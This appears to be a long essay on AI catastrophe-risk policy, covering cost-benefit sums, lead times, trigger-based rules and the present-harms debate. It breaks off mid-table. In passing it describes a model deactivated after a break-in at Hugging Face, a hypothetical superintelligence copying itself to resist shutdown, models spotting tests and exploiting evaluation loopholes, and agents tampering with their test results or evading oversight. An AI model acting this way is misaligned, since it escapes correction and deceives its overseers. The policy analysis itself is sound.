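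An earlier version of Jones's paper compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison shows that a rich country will pay heavily to avoid a risk of that size. But people could see Covid killing their neighbours and had better reason to think distancing would slow it.

Jones adds that the 5% depends on how effective the spending is. His simple calculation gives the value of removing the whole 1% risk. If the spending removed a tenth of the risk, the justified amount would fall to 0.5% of GDP. If it removed 0.1% of the risk, as in the worked example, the amount would fall to 0.005%, or about $1.5 billion a year for an economy of $30 trillion. Depending on how much the work reduces the risk, the justified amount could be larger than most countries' defence budgets or small enough for a few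 wealthy donors to cover.

The programme can pass the test even if a government counts only its own residents. If the United States counted only its 340 million or so residents, the example programme would cost about $294,000 per life with a 20% chance of arrival and $5.9 million with a 1% chance. Both figures are below the lowest value that its health department uses for a life. If the programme removed only 0.01% of the risk, the cost with a 1% chance of arrival would be $59 million per life, and the programme would fail the test.

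Counting future people makes any programme look better, but it also makes the argument easier to reject. With 100 trillion future lives at stake and a 20% chance of arrival, a programme that removed a billionth of the risk would cost about $1 million per life and pass the regulatory test, even though nobody could tell it from a programme that did nothing. The case for it would rest on the number of future people instead of evidence that it works, just as the mugger relies on a trillion lives instead of evidence of his powers.

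## Deciding when to act, and for which arrival date

It may be better to postpone even a programme that is worth its cost, because evidence about AI is accumulating quickly and effort spent today may go to the wrong problem. Waiting makes most sense if people will have further chances to prevent a catastrophe.

### The case for waiting

Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and reconstruct it from popular writing. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an imagined malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that a superintelligence would at first want to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which they thought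 was far off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He assumed they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues arrange the argument roughly like this:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, events would have to pass several checkpoints.
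2. These include building the system at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. People can therefore prevent the threat by making the right decisions along the way.

They think checkpoints are of little use once someone has built a superintelligence. Such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into weapons facilities. It could copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

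This criticism assumes a lot about superintelligence, which would be good at planning and persuasion but would not automatically be able to run power stations and chip factories without human workers. It also leaves out the period when AI is dangerous but people can still stop it. For example, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, but only after the attack had happened. A checkpoint of this kind is therefore adequate only when people can recover from the harm that alerts them.

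Swoboda and colleagues find the decision not to build a superintelligence more promising, but it requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to stop anyone from building it. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and developers understand little of how their models work. Companies competing for profit have reasons to play down a risk. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading company joined.

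Politicians have since shown more willingness to respond. In November 2026, three members of the US Congress cited recent AI incidents when they proposed a law on the most capable models. Richards and his co-authors could fairly point to this as an example of people noticing a problem and intervening. But most of the proposed measures would take 18 months to start, and a checkpoint is of little use if no measures are ready when people reach it.

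### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review by independent experts, describes the choice between acting and waiting as an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly, but evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

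An earlier wording, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, put the danger of waiting more strongly: a sudden leap in ability could "make mitigation impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied the dilemma to loss of control. If that risk is substantial, people will have to solve technical problems and build the capacity to test and govern AI long beforehand. But preparation is costly, and the risk may never materialize.

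Overestimating the risk could draw regulators away from harms they can already measure, while underestimating it could leave safeguards behind AI's abilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes both errors and argues that clearer concepts and better measurement guard against each. Funding better measurement can therefore be sensible even for someone who expects the harm never to happen.

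Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They cite debates over tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy helped to delay regulation and protect industry. These cases are a reason to be wary of the motives behind such calls, but they don't settle how much evidence is enough to justify regulating AI. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape human control.

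Their remedy is more useful than the comparison. They think regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for this. For example, a government that requires companies to report incidents learns something whether or not the reports are alarming. If it waits, it depends on what the companies choose to publish.

### Whether an answer will come in time

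In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord grants that waiting for uncertainty to clear sometimes works. He thinks it will fail for transformative AI, because people will probably remain unsure of the date until the events are upon them. By then they will have time for only the crudest responses.

Ord also warns officials against treating a wide range of dates as permission to pick the one they like. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts consider it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but the mayor would be irresponsible to act as if that were certain.

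The record of 2026 supports Ord only in part. METR's finding about Anthropic gave anyone who had waited for it information about the arrival date, but well-informed people still disagreed widely about that date. Uncertainty can shrink too little or too late to help a government that needs several years to prepare.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, extends the point from uncertainty about the date to uncertainty about the danger. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says this figure is imprecise and meant to highlight how many fundamental debates remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will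 determine the outcome, and that AI development should be paused now.

Experts can disagree about every part of an argument and still have good reason to put the chance that its conclusion is true at 5%, so open questions don't by themselves make the chance of disaster 50%. Even if the debates are likely to stay open, that isn't a reason for a pause in particular. Someone who agrees with Irving that they will probably stay open, but puts the danger at 1%, could reasonably prefer cheaper measures such as research and emergency planning. Irving and Ord both show that "wait until we know" may be a decision never to use any measure that takes years to prepare.

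### How long a measure takes

A measure's lead time is the time from the decision to begin it until it has an effect. The 20% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031 can be spread over the five years from the end of 2026 by assuming the same chance of arrival in each year, provided AI has not already arrived. That yearly chance is 4.4%, because five such years leave an 80% chance of no arrival (0.956⁵ ≈ 0.80).

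A measure that takes three years comes too late if AI arrives within those three years. The chance of that is 1 − 0.956³, or 12.5%. If work starts two years later, the measure is not ready until the end of 2031, and the chance that it comes too late rises to 20%.

The table gives the same calculation for other lead times. It spreads the working distribution's further 30% over the years after 2031, up to 2038, in the same way.

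| Lead time | Too late if work starts at the end of 2026 | Too late if work starts two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | 11% |
| 18 months | 6.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 20% |
| 5 years | 20% | 30% |
| 10 years | 43% | 50% |

Lead time also affects what a programme is worth. The $1 billion programme saves a life for $12,500 only if it is ready for any arrival up to 2031. If it takes three years to have an effect, it can help with only 7.5 of the 20 percentage points of probability for that period, and the cost per expected life saved rises to about $33,000. If it also starts two years late, it saves nobody by 2031.

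A delayed measure might still help with later arrivals, and then the delay can be worthwhile. If we count every arrival up to 2038, a measure that takes three years and starts now has a 37.5% chance of being ready in time (the 50% chance of arrival by 2038 minus the 12.5% chance of arrival before the measure is ready). Starting two years later reduces this to 30%, so the measure loses a fifth of its value. Two years of extra learning would have to make the measure 25% more effective to make up for that. If the chance of arrival by 2031 is 33%, as METR's finding might justify, the learning would have to make it nearly 50% more effective.

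A delay could meet the requirements this calculation sets. A safety technique that researchers improve for two years could easily become 25% better, and a badly written law could do harm for decades. But anyone proposing delay should be able to say what they expect to learn and how much it would improve the measure, since we will know more later about nearly everything.

Officials can put off a quick measure if it takes less time than the warning time, which is the gap between a recognizable sign of danger and the harm. An order to shut down a data centre might take a day, so they can wait for a sign that comes a week before the harm. But the inspectors who would recognize that sign have to be trained before it appears.

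### A law that takes 18 months to start

The proposed SAFE AI Act shows how lead times add up. When its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on November 19, they were still seeking advice on the text. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules.

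A discussion draft existed by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, could enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in ability, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

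Hashim and colleagues consider time the draft's biggest problem. The power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If models keep improving at about twice their earlier pace, as METR found at Anthropic, they would make about as much progress in those 18 months as they previously made in three years.

Congress also has to pass the bill, which so far has one Republican backer. If it became law at the end of 2027, most of it would start in mid-2029, two and a half years after the end of 2026. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, the chance that it arrives before most of the law starts is 11%. If the chance by 2031 is 33%, that figure rises to 18%. These risks are substantial, but the law would probably still start in time, so the delay is a reason to shorten the wait rather than abandon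 the bill.

Congress could write a shorter period into the law. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a programme for testing advanced AI, and would fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day. The 90 days wouldn't start until the bill became law, and according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, its latest action was referral to a Senate committee in September 2025.

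Even after a law takes effect, the people enforcing it may lack the tools they need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed blueprint for federal rules, including outside audits and tests for severe risks, depend on methods that don't exist yet. Companies can't comply in any meaningful way until someone develops them. CAISI would face a similar difficulty under the SAFE AI Act, because it has concentrated on risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks instead of loss of control.

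Governments can move faster in other ways. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A company can hire an auditor in a few weeks, but the auditor's findings still depend on the available tests.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power has the same weakness. If the embedded evaluators are among the measures that take 18 months, the Secretary of Commerce will at first have the power to halt a dangerous model but no staff inside the companies to identify one. Developing the tests now, before any bill passes, would shorten the time all these proposals need to work in practice.

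### Triggers fixed in advance

People who cannot agree on when advanced AI will arrive can sometimes agree on a trigger, an observation that will start a particular action. For example, a company might promise to keep a model off the market if tests show that it can help a beginner make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such promises are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices by law.

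Someone who thinks AI will not automate its own research for 50 years can accept strict rules triggered by that event, since they expect the rules to impose no burden until then. A pessimist who expects it within a year or two gets a commitment that will apply that soon if they are right. The two still have to agree on what to measure, what level triggers the rules, who must act, and how.

The action's lead time determines where to set the trigger. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and a safeguard takes a year to prepare. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double three times during that year, so work on the safeguard has to start when AI reaches 20-hour tasks (160 ÷ 2³). If the length doubles every two months, it will double six times, and the trigger has to be 2.5 hours, which the best models had already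 passed by February 2026. The 160-hour figure is invented, but faster doubling lowers the trigger whatever the danger level. When progress speeds up, AI may already have passed the point at which work on a slow safeguard needed to start.

In November 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, basing that judgment on what it expected from future models. A trigger based on expectations gives more warning than one based on the event itself, which is valuable for anything that takes a long time to prepare. But outsiders cannot easily check a company's expectations, particularly when much of the evidence is secret. Companies and their reviewers can also assess the same models differently, as Anthropic and METR did with the July models.

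Triggers can fail in ways that a fixed date cannot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability until after release. A company can also reinterpret its own threshold when keeping to it would mean losing ground to a competitor. Independent testing and legally binding thresholds would reduce both problems, but they would not help if a model's abilities jumped past both the trigger and the danger level between tests.

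### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Someone who decides to act now still has to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. Work that would help if transformative AI arrived in 2029 might be obsolete by 2045, while a new university department would barely have opened by 2029. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more against early arrival, putting some effort into preparing for it even though it may not happen, because being unprepared would be harmful.

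#### Why early scenarios deserve more than their share

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to put more effort into preparing for early scenarios than their probability alone would justify. If AI comes soon rather than late, people will have had less time to work on safety and far fewer will have had a chance to contribute, so each extra piece of work will be a larger part of the total.

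He assumes that nobody knows the problem's difficulty to within several orders of magnitude. In that case, each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, whether effort goes from 10 units to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra unit therefore adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by the total effort so far.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. Other people will have done 100 units of work by the early date or 1,000 by the late one. Dividing each probability by the work done gives the value of one more unit, which is 0.20 ÷ 100 = 0.0020 if it is aimed at early arrival and 0.80 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0008 if it is aimed at late arrival. The early work is worth 2.5 times as much per unit, although early arrival is only a quarter as likely.

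This advantage disappears if enough people follow the advice. If others are going to do 250 units of early work, another unit is worth the same in either case. The advantage also depends on how quickly the work can be done. If the early case means arrival within five years and the work takes three, it will be ready in time for only 7.5 of the 20 percentage points of probability. The value of a unit of early work then falls to 0.00075, slightly below that of late work. So the argument favours quick preparations for early arrival and gives little support to slow ones.

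Cotton-Barratt's own comparison used different dates. "Soon" meant human-level AI within 20 years of 2015, and "later" meant within the 50 years after that. He multiplied three ratios to compare the direct value of extra work in the two cases, and collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon, compared with later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
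| Relevance of work done now to AI soon, compared with later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work done if AI comes later, compared with soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the early problem looked about three times as valuable. But the lowest estimates multiply to about 0.12 and the highest to 153. The model shows which quantities matter, but readers with no view about those quantities can't use it to decide what to do.

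The probabilities have also changed. A ratio of 0.22 is equivalent to an 18% chance that AI arriving within 70 years would arrive in the first 20, by 2035. The working distribution gives 50% by 2038. That strengthens the case for early work, but people have also responded to the change. Ord thinks those who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival to betting on it, though he isn't sure because nobody can see everything they are doing. If he is right, early arrival is no longer so neglected within that community, even if governments still neglect it.

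#### What slow projects can gain

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that each new researcher draws in others, so a 1% increase in effort today will still be a 1% increase when AI arrives. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one, so an extra unit of work increased the early effort by three times the percentage. Multiplying 3 by the probability ratio of 0.22 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

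He built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work is likely to be several orders of magnitude better than the other, so a very good opportunity of one kind should be better than a typical one of the other. He favoured a portfolio of separate efforts over a single plan meant to cover every date.

Compounding can reverse the result of the worked example. If a unit of late-scenario work eventually produces five units, its value rises from 0.0008 to 0.0040, twice that of early work. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the effect he would have had alone.

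Ord chose that example because it succeeded. The fivefold gain in the calculation has to be an average that includes failed projects. If one new organization in ten multiplies its founders' work fiftyfold and the other nine achieve nothing, the average is five, but most founders will have wasted their time. Funders who support many projects can accept those odds more easily than a person choosing a career.

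The chance that transformative AI will arrive before a slow project is finished reduces the project's value less than people often assume. Ord once thought there wasn't time for him to write another book about existential risk. He now sees a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within the five years a book needs, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. If the chance of arrival were 33%, the book would have to do 1.5 times as much good, and if it were 70%, 3.3 times as much. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance of being too late.

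Some kinds of work are best done early even if nobody knows precisely when advanced AI will arrive. In 2014 Ord argued that choosing a direction, improving one's abilities and helping a field grow are especially valuable at the start, while much of the direct work is better done later, when people can see the problem more clearly. Research that must be done in sequence also needs an early start, because hiring more people at the end can't make up for the missing years. Cotton-Barratt added that direct work on scenarios in which AI arrives early is an exception, because nobody will be able to do it later.

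### Which choices depend on the date

Ord points out that a later arrival would probably come in a very different world. If transformative AI came in 2028, most of today's leading companies and technologies would still be in place. By 2035 the United States would have a different president, a financial crash might have removed some of the leading AI companies, and AI's design might have changed as much as it did in the nine years before he wrote. He also suggests that chip export controls could backfire by giving China a reason and enough time to build a strong chip industry.

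These choices change with the timeline:

| Choice | If arrival is likely within about five years | If arrival is likely to take decades |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Study the models companies are building now | Study problems that would affect many designs, such as how to specify a goal |
| Careers and institutions | Join teams that can contribute soon | Complete a PhD, train students, or found a new field or organization |
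| Regulation | Use existing agencies and fit rules to current companies | Write rules that can survive new companies and new technology |
| Chip export controls | Value the lead they may give in the next few years | Give more weight to the rival industry they may create |
| Political compromise | Accept more to win over people now in power | Accept less, since those people may lose power before AI arrives |
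| A pause in development | It may come at the most important time | It may have to last for decades, or end before it is most useful |

Other choices are much the same for any likely date:

- **Measuring AI's abilities and reporting incidents.** Governments need this information to notice a trigger, and it also helps them avoid unnecessary rules.
- **Developing tests that regulators can use.** The proposed laws depend on them, and people can start before any law passes.
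- **Preparing emergency powers.** A government cannot safely wait for an emergency before deciding who may halt a dangerous model. It also has to decide how a company can appeal, because officials might misuse such a power or act on a false alarm.
- **Describing the date honestly.** Ord warns that when people name a single year and nothing happens, the public may dismiss the whole concern. He expects some of this in 2027 because of the way news outlets reported *AI 2027*.

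## Weighing future risk against harms happening now

Preparing for advanced AI uses money, staff and public attention that could go toward reducing harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and pornographic deepfakes. Critics who make this comparison don't have to claim that human-level AI is far off, because their objection is that hypothetical victims are being put ahead of identifiable ones.

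In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper replying to the editorial, quotes its closing call for serious discussion of "actual risks". But a risk is a chance of harm, so a risk can be actual now even if the harm would come in 2035.

The objection makes a factual claim, that concern about the future diverts effort from the present, and a moral claim, that present harms should come first. Evidence can test only the factual claim.

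### AlgorithmWatch's case

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, published a careful version of the objection in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organization takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus. They agree that future people matter, but they criticize a style of reasoning they associate with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

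Critics argue that talk of superintelligence presents its arrival as inevitable, so officials ask how to align such a system and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. This is a fair criticism of some company leaders, but not of people who assign a probability to its arrival and call for a pause. Readers of forecasts can still make this mistake if they miss a condition, such as the AI Futures Project's assumption that there will be no deliberate slowdown.

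Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by almost endless future generations, the result outweighs anything that affects only people alive today, including violations of their rights. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they add that the 1% is only expert opinion. Their point about future generations does not apply to the cost-per-life example or Jones's calculation, which counted only people alive today.

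They also object that forecasters may neglect dangers with long causal chains because these are hard to model. In their example, human rights violations erode democracy, governments become unable to cooperate, and civilization cannot deal with a threat to its existence. They consider this about as plausible as collapse through misalignment, but concede that showing forecasters have this bias would take research. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) likewise suggests ways AI well short of human level could affect existential risks from other sources. If either is right, some work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction.

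Their last main criticism is that the calculations only look neutral. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, whereas dignity and justice get little weight because they are hard to put into numbers. Loi and colleagues prefer to treat rights as limits on what anyone may do for the sake of a larger total. On that view, a government could not let a company discriminate in return for more safety research. The principle is less helpful to an official dividing a budget between two programmes that both protect people and violate no one's rights.

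Their evidence that money has been misdirected is weak. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, a figure from a 2023 overview of the field. But a donor who had not spent that money on AI safety might have spent it on bed nets rather than on auditing hiring software. They also reviewed job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and found fewer research openings on societal effects than on speculative scenarios. The only example they name of work on societal effects is a job managing OpenAI's environmental and supply-chain responsibilities.

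AlgorithmWatch wants more work on assessing how AI affects fundamental rights, and more investigations of data centres, discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. Loi and colleagues accept that this work and long-term safety research could inform each other, but say that real dialogue is impossible while one side's method gives extinction overwhelming weight. That may be true of arguments about principle, but two groups can still support the same law for different reasons.

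### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection from popular writing as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
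2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from those harms.

For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | What they found |
|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
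| Dominant executives | Executives are prominent, as they were in debates over tobacco and energy, where they played risks down |
| Companies steering discussion to the future | Little evidence; in 2024 Google took its Gemini image generator offline because of inaccurate and biased pictures |
| Legislation about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

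They reject the second premise too, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", but concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data, for example, might do nothing about existential risk. One of the seven researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for the 2023 pause. Their examples also show that companies and politicians did not ignore present harms, but not how much more people would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction.

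The reconstruction concludes only that people are distracted. The further conclusion that people should spend less on existential risk also requires the moral premise. Melanie Mitchell came close to stating that premise when she said in her 2024 interview that the focus on extinction draws attention away from "things that are really important right now".

There are good reasons to give priority to present harms. The victims are certain to exist, investigators can often find out who is responsible, and the remedies are better understood. But the fact that the victims are alive now matters less if transformative AI is expected soon. If it arrived in 2031 and caused a catastrophe, nearly everyone it harmed would be alive today, including job applicants whom biased software now rejects. The choice would then be between preventing a certain, smaller harm and preventing an uncertain, much larger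 one to many of the same people.

### Whether warnings about extinction reduce other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, about 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in subject.

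The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. Headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harms. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

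In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (P = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. The unweighted average of the two is a fall of about 0.16 points, so the experiments are consistent with a small distraction effect but not a large one.

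The participants were members of a paid online panel who read a few headlines once, which is unlike following years of news coverage. They could also rate every harm as serious without giving anything up. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title.

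Warnings about extinction may not draw much public attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on such warnings have not mobilized people for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

Public concern is also distinct from funding or legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an opposing argument that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

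### What legislators and campaigns dealt with

The number of AI bills in American state legislatures rose from under 200 in 2023 to more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Warnings about extinction were common in those years, but most of the laws that passed were about present problems. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 65 on deepfakes, 48% of that year's total, and another 19 on the public sector's own use of AI. In 2026, IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found that bills were concentrating on chatbots, health systems and pricing algorithms, and that the most capable models were also getting closer scrutiny.

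Fear of extinction is probably not why fewer states have passed AI laws in 2026. By the middle of the year 29 states had passed them, compared with 39 a year earlier, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Tech Policy Press suggests that federal efforts to override state laws may have discouraged some states. In December 2025 President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome".

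Congress enacted 147 AI-related laws between January 2020 and March 2025. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* reports that most of them came from annual defence bills and concerned national security. Over the following year, members introduced only six bills explicitly about AI's effects on work, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. If present harms received too little attention in Congress, defence is a more obvious competing priority than extinction risk.

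The best evidence for the distraction argument is a draft federal bill from June 2026. Kovac (2026), in *The Great American AI Act*, complains that the 269-page draft regulates models that might one day cause a catastrophe but ignores software that already discriminates in hiring, housing and insurance. Within hours, the campaign group Public Citizen listed eight kinds of documented harm that the draft left out. The draft would also have overridden state laws meant to deal with such harms, so people could have lost existing protections.

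The draft covered more than catastrophe. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists provisions on cybersecurity, the workforce, education and research, and reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. A law on the most capable models also doesn't have to override the states, since the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would let them adopt stricter rules. Critics can oppose the draft's clause on state laws, which is what would have harmed present victims, without opposing the rest.

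#### The 2026 midterm campaigns

Candidates in November's elections talked mostly about AI's present effects. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) names job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the main themes in both parties. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports an analysis of 717 campaigns that ran digital advertisements mentioning data centres. Of the 685 that took a clear position, 636 criticized data centres or wanted more regulation, and only 10 defended them. Most campaigns spent less than $500 each, and the total was only about $3.3 million.

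Tech Oversight, which campaigns to hold technology companies to account, published a broader count in *The AI Election* (2026). It found advertisements on that theme in 136 federal and governors' races, with spending of perhaps $60 million. The search terms included "data center", "big tech" and "kids online" but nothing about extinction, so the count cannot show how often candidates raised that subject.

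Legislation on future risks gained ground despite concern about present harms. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) notes that voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres. Hashim also expects Congress to pass a strong law early in 2027 that mandates testing of the most capable models. The law is only a prediction, but both agendas advanced in the same election, which would be surprising if each gained only at the other's expense.

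*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says that distraction does happen, but that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That assumption is reasonable for public opinion and the number of bills, but poor for a small agency's staff, who can work on only one thing at a time.

### Two measures that serve both aims

A law that requires companies to report AI incidents could help people worried about either kind of harm. According to Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*, a bill to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents has been with a Senate committee since July 2026.

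Who benefits from such a law depends on which incidents companies must report. Suppose they had to report only incidents that caused at least $10 million of damage. The losses from hiring software that wrongly rejected thousands of older applicants might never reach that threshold, because nobody would add them up. An agent's failed attempt to tamper with its own test results would not reach it either, although researchers studying loss of control would badly want to know about it. A better rule would cover any incident that affected many people, and any attempt by an AI system to gain unauthorized access or evade oversight, whatever the damage.

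One office could receive all the reports. It would need consistent counts of common harms to show whether a problem was growing, but a rare event such as the break-in at Hugging Face would need a detailed investigation. Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the problem. A rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision, and nobody will report behaviour that an AI system successfully hides.

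Outside testing can find problems that nobody has reported. AlgorithmWatch has tested chatbots around regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that their safeguards did not reliably recognize and protect regional candidates. California legislators want independent audits of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to check that they are safe for children. According to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), their bill would have the auditors send their findings to the state, and by August it had passed votes in both the Assembly and the Senate.

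Testers who look for danger to children and testers who look for signs of a takeover both need access to the model that the public will use, permission to publish their findings, and protection from being sued for trying to break the model. They also need to know whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A state that solved these problems for companion chatbots would have solved part of the problem for more dangerous systems.

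The overlap has limits, because present harms and future risks can require different expertise even when the same rules cover both. Judging whether a chatbot is harming a lonely teenager takes knowledge of child psychology, while testing whether an agent can escape a secure computer takes knowledge of security engineering.

### Dividing a small team of testers

Future risks and present harms do compete for staff at the federal centre that evaluates AI models, which the SAFE AI Act would give new powers. The centre has had changes of leadership and staff, and WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask whether these have reduced its capacity. WilmerHale also expects questions about cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency, which deals with attacks that criminals are already using AI to carry out. A larger budget would help eventually, but an agency cannot train experienced testers quickly.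 Until it does, each tester who studies loss of control is unavailable for other work.

Suppose the centre has one spare team and three possible assignments. The table shows how much good each would do, in invented units. The figures for arrival already allow for the chances that transformative AI is harmless and that the work fails.

| Assignment | Good done in any case | Extra good if transformative AI arrives | Expected total at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
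|---|---|---|---|---|---|
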